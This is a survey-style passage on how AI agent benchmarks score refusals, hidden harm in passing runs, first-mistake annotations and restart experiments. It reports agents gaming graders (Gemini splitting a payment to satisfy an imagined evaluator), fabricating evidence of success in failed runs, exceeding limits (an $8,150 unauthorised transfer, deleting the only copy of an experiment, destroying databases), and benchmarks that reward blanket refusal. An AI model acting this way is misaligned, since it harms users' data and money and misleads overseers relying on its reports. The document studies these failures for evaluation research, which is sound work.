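Graders can also fail an agent for refusing correctly. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether agents misuse stored information in 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks. Two of the risks are passing one user's information to another and forgetting an earlier restriction, such as an instruction not to send something. By default, the benchmark fails any agent that refuses to act. A second rule passes the agent on these two risks if it calls no tool and replies with a refusal.

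The researchers publish the second rule's results in an online repository rather than in the paper, but the default results limit how much the rule could change each model's score. On forgotten restrictions, the five small models pass 21 to 24 of the 24 episodes, so counting refusals as passes could add at most three. On leaked information, they pass between 1 and 10. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, passes only one, the fewest. The second rule would give it a perfect score if all 23 of its failures were refusals, and would leave its score unchanged if they were all leaks. An evaluator can't tell from the default score alone whether this model is the most careless of the five or the most cautious.

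The second rule has the opposite weakness, because a model that refuses everything would pass all 48 episodes. Of the 40 benchmarks reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), 24 measure only safety, so they also cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses every request. Another 12 report usefulness separately, three combine it with safety in one score, and one tests for unnecessary refusals.

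Jiang and colleagues also re-scored runs in a simpler way. Twenty episodes had required answers in a format that no model produced in full. The researchers corrected the expected answers for 19 of these and regraded the stored runs. This changed 39 of 600 scores but not the order of the models within each risk.

### Harm in runs that pass

One of the three combined scores is completion under policy, from ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that work in web browsers. It counts a finished task only if the agent broke none of the rules that applied to it. A plain completion rate counts every finished task, so the difference between the two is the share of runs that finished the task but broke a rule.

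Suppose the booking agent must follow a rule never to buy a non-refundable fare before checking the visa requirements. Buying at once has a completion rate of 40%, but its rate of completion under policy is 0. Checking first scores 70% on both measures. Declining scores 0 on both, so completion under policy, unlike a pure safety score, gives no credit for inactivity. But like pass-or-fail scoring, it gives the same score to a run that wastes money on a fare and a run that ends with nothing booked.

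How much the measure reveals depends on the rules it enforces. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to use the money from a truck sale to repay a loan and then divide the remainder. Sol divided the money correctly in two of eight attempts, but both times it repaid the loan under an approval for a slightly different amount. These attempts would pass a check of the balances alone, but they fail one that includes approvals. Sol paid the amount owed, which was $20.47 less than the approved figure. A yes-or-no check of approvals treats this as no less serious than Gemini's unauthorised transfer, which was $8,150 over the limit.

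*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applies a similar audit to τ-bench. It checks separately whether the agent followed the company's policy and whether it described that policy correctly to the customer. An agent that processes a refund correctly but misstates the refund rules would pass the first check and fail the second. Reading the logs also shows what went wrong in a failed booking. The unsafe actions reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) include GPT-5 completing a purchase with the wrong payment method and another agent exceeding the customer's budget.

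Many harmful actions break no written rule. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such actions in 2,518 runs of coding, command-line and biology tasks. They used language models to judge whether each suspicious action was necessary and whether the agent could have reversed it. The main judge model flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. It rated all of them unnecessary and 75% irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

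Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action. That is 0.3% to 1.2% of the roughly 1,150 solved runs implied by other figures in the paper. Scoring all of these runs as zero would lower the success rate by about one percentage point at most, which would rarely change a ranking. Such a small drop would understate the harm to a user who lost weeks of computation, so an evaluator should report these actions as a separate count.

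Marking each step as correct or incorrect doesn't solve the problem either. People had already labelled the steps in these runs this way, and 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps they had marked correct. Deleting a directory can be a sensible step towards finishing the task and still destroy something not mentioned in the task.

### The limits of stored runs

A developer choosing between existing agents can often re-score runs from both to find which agent each rule would select, as in Bank-World. This works only if the logs contain the necessary evidence. When Qin and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the requirements, and the successful and unsuccessful runs received the same score in 58 of 74 pairs.

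Re-scoring cannot show what an agent would have done under a different rule. For example, 100 stored runs in which the booking agent buys at once average −0.20 with a penalty of 1 for each wasted fare. An agent that knew about the penalty, or had trained with it, might check the visa rules first and average 0.60, but that figure cannot be calculated from the stored runs.

Agents sometimes act on their beliefs about the grader. While developing Bank-World, Rupawalla recorded a run in which Gemini had to pay a customer $204 and considered using a single credit. It reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and paid $121 and $83 instead. The task did not require two deposits, and a single credit would also have given the customer the right amount.

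## What annotated failures show about early mistakes

To find where a failed run went wrong, researchers ask people to read the record step by step and mark the mistake that led to the failure. Re-scoring the run can change its score but doesn't locate that mistake. The marked mistake tends to come early in the run on command-line tasks and later on some other tasks. When the person marking it knows the result, their choice is little evidence of how much the agent's chances dropped at that step.

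### Three moments in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both now outdated). Each model worked with three different scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The agents failed in 1,184 runs and succeeded in 610. In each failed run, annotators looked for three moments:

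- **The decisive error** is the one that determined the failure. It need not be the agent's first error.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery.
- **The first visible sign** is the first output that reveals the error, if there is one.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder with the command "cd". The command failed without printing anything, and the agent treated the lack of output as success. By step 6 it was locked into the wrong folder, where it went on to write every page of the site. At step 23 it tried to add its work to the repository and got the error "not a git repository". The annotators put the decisive error at step 2, lock-in at step 6 and the first visible sign at step 23.

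In half of the failed runs, the decisive error occurred by step 7, while the median run lasted 27 steps. The median step was around 12 for lock-in and near 16 for the first visible sign. Within a single run, though, the gap between the decisive error and lock-in was usually short, with a median of one step. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, and a gap of more than ten steps in 239 runs (20%).

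The median gap of one step measures how soon agents stopped making useful corrections, not how soon most failures became impossible to repair. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable only because they saw no recovery from it, and another attempt from the same point might have gone better. Files in the wrong folder can usually be copied to the right one, so the website agent could probably have saved its work at step 7, and perhaps at step 23.

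The most common trigger, in 31% of failed runs, was an assumption the agent hadn't checked. One agent had to create a shared folder and began its command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights. The system reported that it had no program called sudo. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually set up the folder somewhere else. But its second command must already have created the folder in the right place, because otherwise the shell would have stopped before the part that produced the error. Errors like this one, in which the agent ignored or misread information it could have used, made up 58% of decisive errors. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for another 33%.

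Few agents stopped soon after lock-in. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26%, it made up evidence of success at some point, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A grader that relies on the agent's own report would give credit for them.

The study leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so it reveals little about agents that fail because they use up their budget. A careful agent that runs out of time while checking would not appear among the failures studied.

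### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues, whose audit found destructive actions in solved runs, also had people mark the first mistake in their 2,518 runs. Most of these runs were on Terminal-Bench, 565 were on software repair tasks from SWE-bench, and 102 were on BixBench, a set of biological data analyses. Annotators counted a step as a mistake if it met three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision, as opposed to only reading something.
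- The decision is wrong on the evidence the agent has at that point.
- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

The second condition excludes errors that resulted from information the agent couldn't have had. Taken literally, the third would make every mistake fatal, but agents still solved the task in 343 of the roughly 1,120 runs that contained a mistake. The annotators must have applied it more loosely, to steps that headed in a wrong direction. Rahman and colleagues call those 343 runs recovered, which gives a recovery rate of 30.5%.

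Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error. That is a share of successes, so it can't be compared directly with the 30.5%, which is a share of runs with a mistake. About 433 of the 610 successes contained an error, and all 1,184 failures contained a decisive one. Agents therefore succeeded in about 27% of the roughly 1,617 runs with an error.

| | Zhao and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Rahman and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Rahman and colleagues, all runs |
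|---|---|---|---|
| Solved runs that contain a mistake | 71% | 23% | 30% |
| Runs with a mistake that the agent still solved | 27% | 19% | 30.5% |
| Failed runs with no single decisive mistake | 0% | 43% | 43% |

The recovery rates are similar, but the studies disagree about how common mistakes are. Zhao and colleagues counted many small errors in successful runs and found a decisive error in every failure. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in 588 failures, which seemed to go wrong gradually. If they had assigned a mistake to each of those failures, their recovery rate would be 20%.

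The similar rates are also weaker confirmation than they look, because the two studies probably labelled many of the same runs. Both took Terminal-Bench runs from CodeTracer, a published collection that supplied 71% of Zhao and colleagues' data.

Recovery depended heavily on the task. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software repair tasks but only 19% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a coding agent can see from a failing test that its repair hasn't worked. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects how many runs of each kind they collected.

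Some of these recoveries may be luck. Suppose the booking agent buys a non-refundable fare without checking the visa rules, and the dates turn out to be valid. An annotator could reasonably mark the purchase as a mistake on the evidence available. The run would then count as a recovery even though the agent never corrected anything.

It is less clear whether noticing a mistake helps. On Terminal-Bench, agents that noticed their first mistake solved 18% of tasks, and those that didn't solved 16%. In software repair, the two rates were equal. Zhao and colleagues seem to find that noticing does help. In their data, agents responded to an error signal before lock-in, the point where recovery becomes impossible, in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Responding takes more than noticing, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison is also uneven. A successful run never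 reaches lock-in, so a response at any point counts, while in a failed run only responses before lock-in count.

### Early in some tasks, late in others

In Traverse, the benchmark Rahman and colleagues released from part of their data, the first mistake on Terminal-Bench came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 24 steps. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings. In software repair, the first mistake came later, at step 14 of 23. Coding agents usually begin by reading files and reproducing the fault, which leaves less room for an early wrong decision.

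The step labels from Fan and colleagues show a similar spread. They cover runs by five models on 200 tasks from four benchmarks. In the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, the first error tended to come late, often when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. In HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents must search for information to answer questions, many first errors came at step 1. These were often badly formed tool calls, which may do no harm beyond using up a turn, so the position of a mistake is a poor guide to how much damage it did.

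Fan and colleagues also compared the share of wrong steps in failed and successful runs. In τ²-Bench, it was 48% in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. They conclude that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, not because of one bad action. But their labels can't distinguish these explanations, because under their rule for dependent steps, a single early mistake can produce many −1 labels in a row.

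Rahman and colleagues report a related pattern on Terminal-Bench, where 5.3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that followed a wrong one. Errors probably lead to further errors, but some of the clustering may come from differences in difficulty. An agent that doesn't understand a task will make many mistakes in a row even if none of them causes the next.

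About 84% of the failed coding and command-line runs ended on a step that annotators marked correct. A grader that looks only at the end of the record and doesn't test the result would miss most of these failures.

### Failures that nearly succeed

Many failed runs in *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to success than they should have if agents usually made irreparable mistakes at the start. *ClawForge* gave seven models 362 office tasks to complete from a command line, each starting with some work already done, out of date or contradictory. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most full passes, at 45.3%, and an average partial-credit score of 0.79. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked fourth on full passes, at 40.6%, but had the highest average partial credit, at 0.82. If a full pass scores 1, the two models' failed runs averaged about 0.61 and 0.70.

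An agent can earn some of that credit without doing any work. In one task, the agent must add a missing calendar event and a handoff file while leaving an existing to-do item alone. The grader checks that the item is still there and that the agent hasn't created a duplicate, and an agent that did nothing would pass both checks. High partial credit is therefore weaker evidence that the agent nearly succeeded than it appears.

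A near miss can also start with an early mistake. In one group of tasks, the agent has to resume interrupted work. A to-do item and a meeting already exist, and only a file and an email are missing. Agents that don't look first tend to create the item and the meeting again. Even if they then write the file and send the email correctly, as they may, the duplicates make them fail. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of these tasks and Kimi-K2.5 passed 17%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the agent looked before acting.

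A duplicate meeting is usually a small nuisance that a user can delete in seconds, but it may permanently fail the agent, depending on how the evaluator writes the check. In a similar task, the check for duplicates looks for any new to-do item among the recorded effects of the agent's commands, so deleting the item afterwards might not restore the pass.

Other near misses come from stopping too soon. In the hardest group, the agent has to remove an outdated task and create the correct one with its calendar event. No model passed more than 17% of these tasks, and models usually failed by doing half of the replacement and stopping as if the work were complete. Lai and colleagues describe these patterns but don't count how many failures belong to each, so their results can't show whether early or late mistakes are more common. *WildClawBench* (2026) found a similar mix of endings in 169 failed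 runs, where agents more often produced wrong or partial work than nothing.

### Actions that change something

The duplicates above came from mutating actions. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether deviations in such actions predict failure better than deviations in other steps. They used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, where mutating actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps. For each run, they counted the mutating actions and compared the count with that of a successful reference run. A run with one cancellation too many, or one too few, has a mutating distance of 1. They calculated a distance for non-mutating actions, such as searches, in the same way.

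They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each distance changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An odds ratio of 0.10 means that each extra or missing action is associated with 90% lower odds of success.

| Model | Airline, mutating | Airline, non-mutating | Retail, mutating | Retail, non-mutating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
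| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Take an agent that succeeds 70% of the time when its counts match the reference. With Claude Sonnet 4's airline figures, one mutating deviation would lower its chance to about 9%, while one non-mutating deviation would lower it only to about 65%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest reductions as 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but its table has them the other way round.)

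Much of this difference comes from τ-bench's grading, which is based only on the final database. An extra search leaves the database unchanged, so it can cause a failure only indirectly, for example by using up a turn. An extra or missing refund makes the database wrong, so the run fails unless the agent corrects it. The regression would therefore show a large effect for mutating actions even if agents made most of their errors of judgement while reading and searching.

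A deviation from the answer key may not be a mistake. In one of the original airline tasks, the key includes sending a traveller a $150 certificate that the airline's policy doesn't allow. An agent that follows the policy takes one fewer mutating action than the key requires, so it fails. Cuadron and colleagues found enough errors of this kind to limit the achievable score to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks, and published a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified.

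The distances also don't depend on when a deviation happened. An unnecessary cancellation counts the same at step 3 as at step 20, so the regression isn't evidence that early mistakes matter more than late ones.

Cuadron and colleagues' test of a safeguard is better evidence that mutating actions deserve special care. Before each such action, the system asks the customer to confirm it and can also remind the agent of the relevant rules. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmation alone, and to 78.7% with both measures. But on the corrected retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 82.3% to 81.0% with the full system. A confirmation also gives the simulated customer another chance to correct the agent, and the researchers didn't test whether asking the same number of questions before harmless steps would have helped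 as much.

A mutating action can be reversible, and irreversible ones seem uncommon in ordinary use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents can often undo their changes.

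This figure is a share of calls, not runs. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, a run of 30 calls would have about a 21% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 100 calls about a 55% chance. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as customer messaging, so the true chances could be quite different. Anthropic couldn't link its customers' calls into runs or always tell real actions from tests. The figure also includes irreversible actions that were correct.

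### Finding the mistake without hindsight

If a mistake is plain from the record, a capable reader should be able to find it without being told the result. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Language models did much worse at matching the final human labels. The best of six models found the exact step in 26.8% of faulty software repair runs and 32.3% of those on Terminal-Bench. On the much shorter biology runs, the best result was 63.2%. All six models have since been superseded, so current ones may do better.

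When Rahman and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the human label, the models' best scores rose to 48.7% in software repair and 54.2% on Terminal-Bench. That is accurate enough to help a developer debug an agent by hand, but a three-step error could easily move the blame from a purchase to the search before it.

Models seem more accurate in Fan and colleagues' data, where the best one identified the first error in 65.8% of runs. Those runs were shorter, and the figure includes runs without errors, which a model gets right by reporting none. The models tended to mark too many steps as correct and had particular trouble judging harmless exploratory steps. A step grader with these tendencies could approve a reckless purchase and misjudge a sensible check.

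Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on their human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the success rate reached 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Scout chose by estimating whether each whole run was correct, so although the gain shows that training on the labels can be useful, it doesn't show that the labelled steps caused the failures.

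Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise lock-in during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs, half of them failures, without being told how they ended. Its reports that a run had passed lock-in were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the cases when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Either the model read the runs poorly or the labels depend partly on knowing what happened next, and the experiment can't show which.

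Claude Opus 4.6 may also have influenced Zhao and colleagues' human labels, because it drafted the annotations before two people reviewed each failed run and settled on the final ones. The reviewers agreed very closely on the three moments, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, but this may be partly because they started from the same draft. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the same model found the exact first mistake in only 7.2% of faulty software repair runs and 24.6% of faulty Terminal-Bench runs, so an annotator who accepted its suggestions too readily would often have been misled.

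Fan and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data, where annotators could also see labels suggested by models. A separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84% of steps, compared with 89% agreement among the original annotators. The suggestions therefore seem to have had a modest effect on those labels. A similar check of Zhao and colleagues' three moments would be useful.

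### Why failures need a comparison

Even perfect agreement about a mistake wouldn't show how much it reduced the agent's chance of success. For the booking agent that buys immediately in half of its runs, about 67% of failures begin with an immediate purchase, but so do 36% of successes. Someone who read only the failures would see the purchase often but couldn't tell how often runs that began with it succeeded.

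Annotators who know the result may also put too much blame on one step. In a failed run that began with the purchase, they would probably mark the purchase as the decisive error, since everything that went wrong followed from it. The purchase would then get all of the blame, although the decision to buy accounts for only 27% of the loss and the invalid dates account for the rest. Measuring that share on a real task requires restarting the run from before and after the marked step.

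## Restart experiments: measuring where a run was lost

Most studies of failed agents never restart a run. For example, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that AgentLocate defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the result, but uses a language model to infer that step from the log. Shen and colleagues instead returned an agent to many points in its own failed runs, let it continue, and counted how often it succeeded.

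### Replaying a failed run

Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an openly downloadable model, on 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each problem eight times and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 problems every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 problems that it solved two to six times. A problem the agent never solves can't be used to find where a run lost its chance of success, because the run had none at the start.

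To resume a run from step 20, the researchers need the files exactly as they were after that step. They repeat the recorded commands in order in a fresh copy of the environment, then compare every output and every changed file with the original record. They ignore harmless differences such as timestamps, and drop the run if anything else differs. Of the 94 runs they tried to replay, 70 passed. Most of the other 24 were dropped because they printed values that change each time, such as random tokens. The final study covers 47 failed runs, from 18 of the 21 problems.

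The agent then receives its recorded messages up to the chosen step, with nothing added, and continues with a new random seed and whatever steps remain. Each such attempt is a continuation. Trying every step many times would be too expensive, so the researchers concentrate on the places where the success rate seems to change:

1. They run eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from just before the end.
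2. Where the success rate falls by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points, they test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval until they have the drop between two consecutive steps. They do this for up to three drops per run.
3. They raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. They look for the point of no return, starting from the first point with no successes. A point qualifies if the agent's chance of success is below 15% with 95% confidence.
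5. They run at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each step that a judge model has marked as the first mistake.

In the fourth stage, a point qualifies if none of its 24 continuations succeeds, which puts the upper bound on the agent's chance of success at 10%. A single success raises the bound to 19% and disqualifies the point. The agent may therefore still have a small chance of success after its point of no return. In two runs, its chance was below the threshold before it had done anything. It had solved those problems in two of eight attempts, probably by luck.

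The whole procedure took 331 continuations per run on average, and 15,576 in total.

### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues smooth each run's success rates into a curve that never rises, and look for the largest single drop. They call a failure a "cliff" if that drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. By this test, 17 of the 47 failures were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

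In one sudden failure, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the fault must be in a different class and searched the files for it, and none of 32 continuations from there succeeded. Nothing on disk had changed, so a fresh agent given the same files would have had its usual chance of success. The run had passed its point of no return only because of the agent's mistaken belief, and it had not reached a dead end.

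In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent formed a wrong theory of the bug at step 7, but 20 of 32 continuations from that step still succeeded. Its chance of success dwindled over roughly the next twenty steps as it pursued the theory. The chance of success can also rise. In a run on the web framework Django, the agent succeeded in 2 of 8 continuations from step 60 and in all 8 from step 70, yet the original run failed. The smoothing hides such recoveries, although the researchers found only two clear ones.

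The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later. That median was two steps for sudden failures and 13 for gradual ones.

Zhao and colleagues' annotators also tended to place the decisive error early, but they put lock-in a median of only one step later. Differences between the tasks and hindsight may each explain part of the gap, since an annotator who knows that a run never recovered can easily overlook a recovery that was possible. The large share of gradual failures is consistent with the many failed runs in which Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point.

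Some of the measured loss comes from the step limit. About 31% of the continuations ran out of steps, and the researchers counted them as failures. They repeated the first stage on ten runs, this time giving every continuation the full 100 steps. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and came later in the other four.

### Do first-mistake labels mark the drop?

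Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read the 47 failed runs and looked for the first mistake in each one, using Rahman and colleagues' definition. They marked a step in 162 of their 188 answers and reported no mistake in the other 26. Of the marked steps, 67 came before the largest drop in the agent's success rate, 7 coincided with it, 45 came between it and the point of no return, and 43 came after that point. The success rate did not fall at 107 of the 162 marked steps (66%).

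| Problem | Type of loss | Largest drop | Point of no return | Both GPT-6 models | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib spacing | Sudden | Step 6 | Step 6 | Step 17 | Step 17 | Step 49 |
| Requests proxy failure | Sudden | Step 25 | Step 29 | Step 24 | Step 35 | Step 35 |
| SymPy algebra | Gradual | Step 6 | Step 28 | Step 7 | Step 34 | Step 34 |
| Django 16938 | Gradual | Step 11 | Step 11 | Step 11 | Step 16 | No mistake |
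| Scikit-learn 10908 | Sudden | Step 19 | Step 19 | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |

In the Scikit-learn run, the agent's chance of success fell by about 65 percentage points to zero at step 19, but none of the four models found anything wrong. When the researchers later restarted the agent from scratch on the same problem with the remaining steps, it succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts.

The newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5 and 3 for o3. Successful runs often contain errors, so the marked mistakes may be real. But the models were told to mark a mistake that contributed to a wrong outcome, and successful runs have no such mistake.

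An annotator can correctly label a step as an error even if the success rate doesn't fall there, because the prefix value already reflects the mistakes the agent is likely to make next. For example, a coding agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis will nearly always write the wrong fix, so it has almost no chance of success even before it writes the fix. An annotator who marks the fix is right that the code is wrong, but a controller that restarted the agent at that step would have wasted all the steps since the diagnosis.

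Sampling noise also inflates the 66%. With 16 continuations on each side, a true fall from 40% to 30% would show up as no fall about a third of the time. After the point of no return, the success rate is already near zero, so it can barely fall further.

The position of the largest drop is uncertain too. When Shen and colleagues simulated their whole procedure on the measured curves, it picked exactly the right step in 28% of simulations and came within three steps in 47%. Even a perfect judge would therefore disagree with the measured step in many runs. Still, 7 answers out of 188 is under 4%. A fairer measure is the share of the total loss that falls within one step of the label. It was 16% for the GPT-6 models and 4% for a randomly chosen step, so their labels contain a little information about where the run was lost.

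All four judges are OpenAI models. As a check, Claude Opus 5.5 and one human annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs and the 10 successful ones, without knowing the results. Claude marked a mistake in none of the successful runs and the human in one, so both were much less prone to false alarms than the four judges. But among the marked steps where the researchers could measure the change in success rate, the rate didn't fall at 9 of Claude's 12 steps and 5 of the human's 10. These samples are small, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

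### Choosing between finished runs

First-mistake labels can still be useful for picking the best of several attempts. Scout, the small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels, raised success on Terminal-Bench and, to a lesser extent, on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% |
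| BixBench | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Part of the gain comes from having several attempts to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, reached 84.3% when choosing from the same Terminal-Bench runs. Scout's lead of about 6 points over Gemini equals roughly five of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

These results don't conflict with those of Shen and colleagues. To reject a bad run, a model only has to detect that the fix is wrong, even if the agent went wrong twenty steps earlier. Scout's training also rewarded it for judging correctly whether the whole run contained a mistake, so the step labels may not fully explain its results.

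### Reading, editing and booking

In 81% of the failed runs, the largest drop fell on a step where the agent only read something. This is weak evidence that reading is dangerous, because 75% of all steps were reads and, with 47 runs, the difference could easily be chance. The clearer finding is that only 6% of the largest drops fell on edits, while the judge models put 31% of their labels there. Their definition excludes passive reads, which makes them more likely to label edits.

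Cuadron and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in τ-bench, where deviations in mutating actions predicted failure far better than deviations in searches. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks and their graders. The τ-bench grader checks the database that those actions change, sometimes permanently, whereas a coding agent can rewrite a bad edit any time before it submits.

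The studies also measure different things. A count of wrong actions records when damage reaches the database, while a value curve falls when damage becomes likely. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. Labels from customer-service tasks support this. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), 61% of critical errors on τ²-Bench were reasoning errors and only 6% were errors in the action itself. Web agents also tend to go wrong before they commit to anything. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same web tasks, and for most agents the first wrong turn was usually opening the wrong item's page.

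Suppose the booking agent misreads the visa page and after that nearly always buys the wrong fare. Its value curve would fall at the misreading and stay flat at the purchase, but asking the customer to confirm the fare could still prevent the wrong purchase. The best place for a safeguard can therefore be later than the step where the agent made the mistake. Value curves for τ²-Bench, whose database an evaluator can reset, would show how often this happens.

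### What a fresh start gains

If a run is going badly, a controller can abandon it and restart the agent with the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh start would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing. They estimated what different restart rules would achieve on the 18 problems.

| When the agent starts again | Success on the failed runs | Success over all runs |
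|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Over all runs, the measured restart point raises success from 0.44 to 0.57, while the judges' labels lower it by 3 to 8 points. On the failed runs alone, though, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels do slightly better than the measured point. The order changes because the researchers treat successful runs differently for the two methods. They have value curves only for failures, so they assume that a controller using measured values would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, and that one using labels would interrupt successful runs as often as the judge marked mistakes in them. If the controller using labels also knew which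 runs would succeed, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would probably have done at least as well as the measured restart point. The comparison shows that false alarms do substantial harm, but it is weak evidence about whether the labels are in the right place.

The researchers then ran the restarts. Thirty of the failed runs had a restart point, and the agent made eight fresh attempts for each. It succeeded in 39% of these 240 attempts, compared with the estimated 45%. Continuing instead of restarting would have succeeded 26% of the time.

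In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. Fresh attempts there succeeded 26% of the time, against a measured 27% for continuing, a difference that can only be noise. In the other 17 runs, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose points where continuing looked poor, but it is large enough to show that abandoning a failing run can help.

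The 18 problems make up only 12% of the set of 150. If restarts did not improve success on the others, a 13-point improvement on these 18 would raise overall success by about 1.6 points.

The researchers repeated the study with a weaker agent from the same family, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its runs. Of its 60 failures, 20 were sudden and 40 gradual, and the largest drop in success rate came a median of 27% of the way through the run. The success rate did not fall at 63% of the judges' labels, and only 14 of their 240 answers matched the largest drop. Restarting at the measured point raised the success rate by 5 points, while restarting at each judge's labels again lowered it. But 58% of this agent's continuations ran out of steps, well above the researchers' limit of 35%, so its curves partly measure slowness.

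A working controller has to predict failure from an unfinished run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. They set its alarm to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch after an alarm raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because false alarms and failed retries cancelled almost all of the benefit. The rate rose to 71.8% when the new agent could inspect the stopped run's code changes and apply or discard them, without seeing that run's messages.

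### Correcting a run partway through

A controller can also leave the agent running and send it advice. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested this at every step except the last in 1,864 runs, with two agents on three benchmarks. They inserted one message at a time and let the agent finish, producing about 82,000 continuations. The message could be a request that the agent reflect or criticise its work, a warning about common failures, or the next action as supplied by a stronger model.

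On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code, advice at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other. Some of this loss would occur without the advice, because an agent that succeeded once may fail when it repeats the rest of the task. But advising one of the agents in every run, at a step chosen from training data, cut its overall success rate by 9.9 points.

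The best step to correct was often one that did not look wrong. In failed runs that advice could rescue, advice helped most in the middle of the run, but a judge model usually placed the first error in the last third. Advice at a step judged wrong improved results less than advice at a step judged correct.

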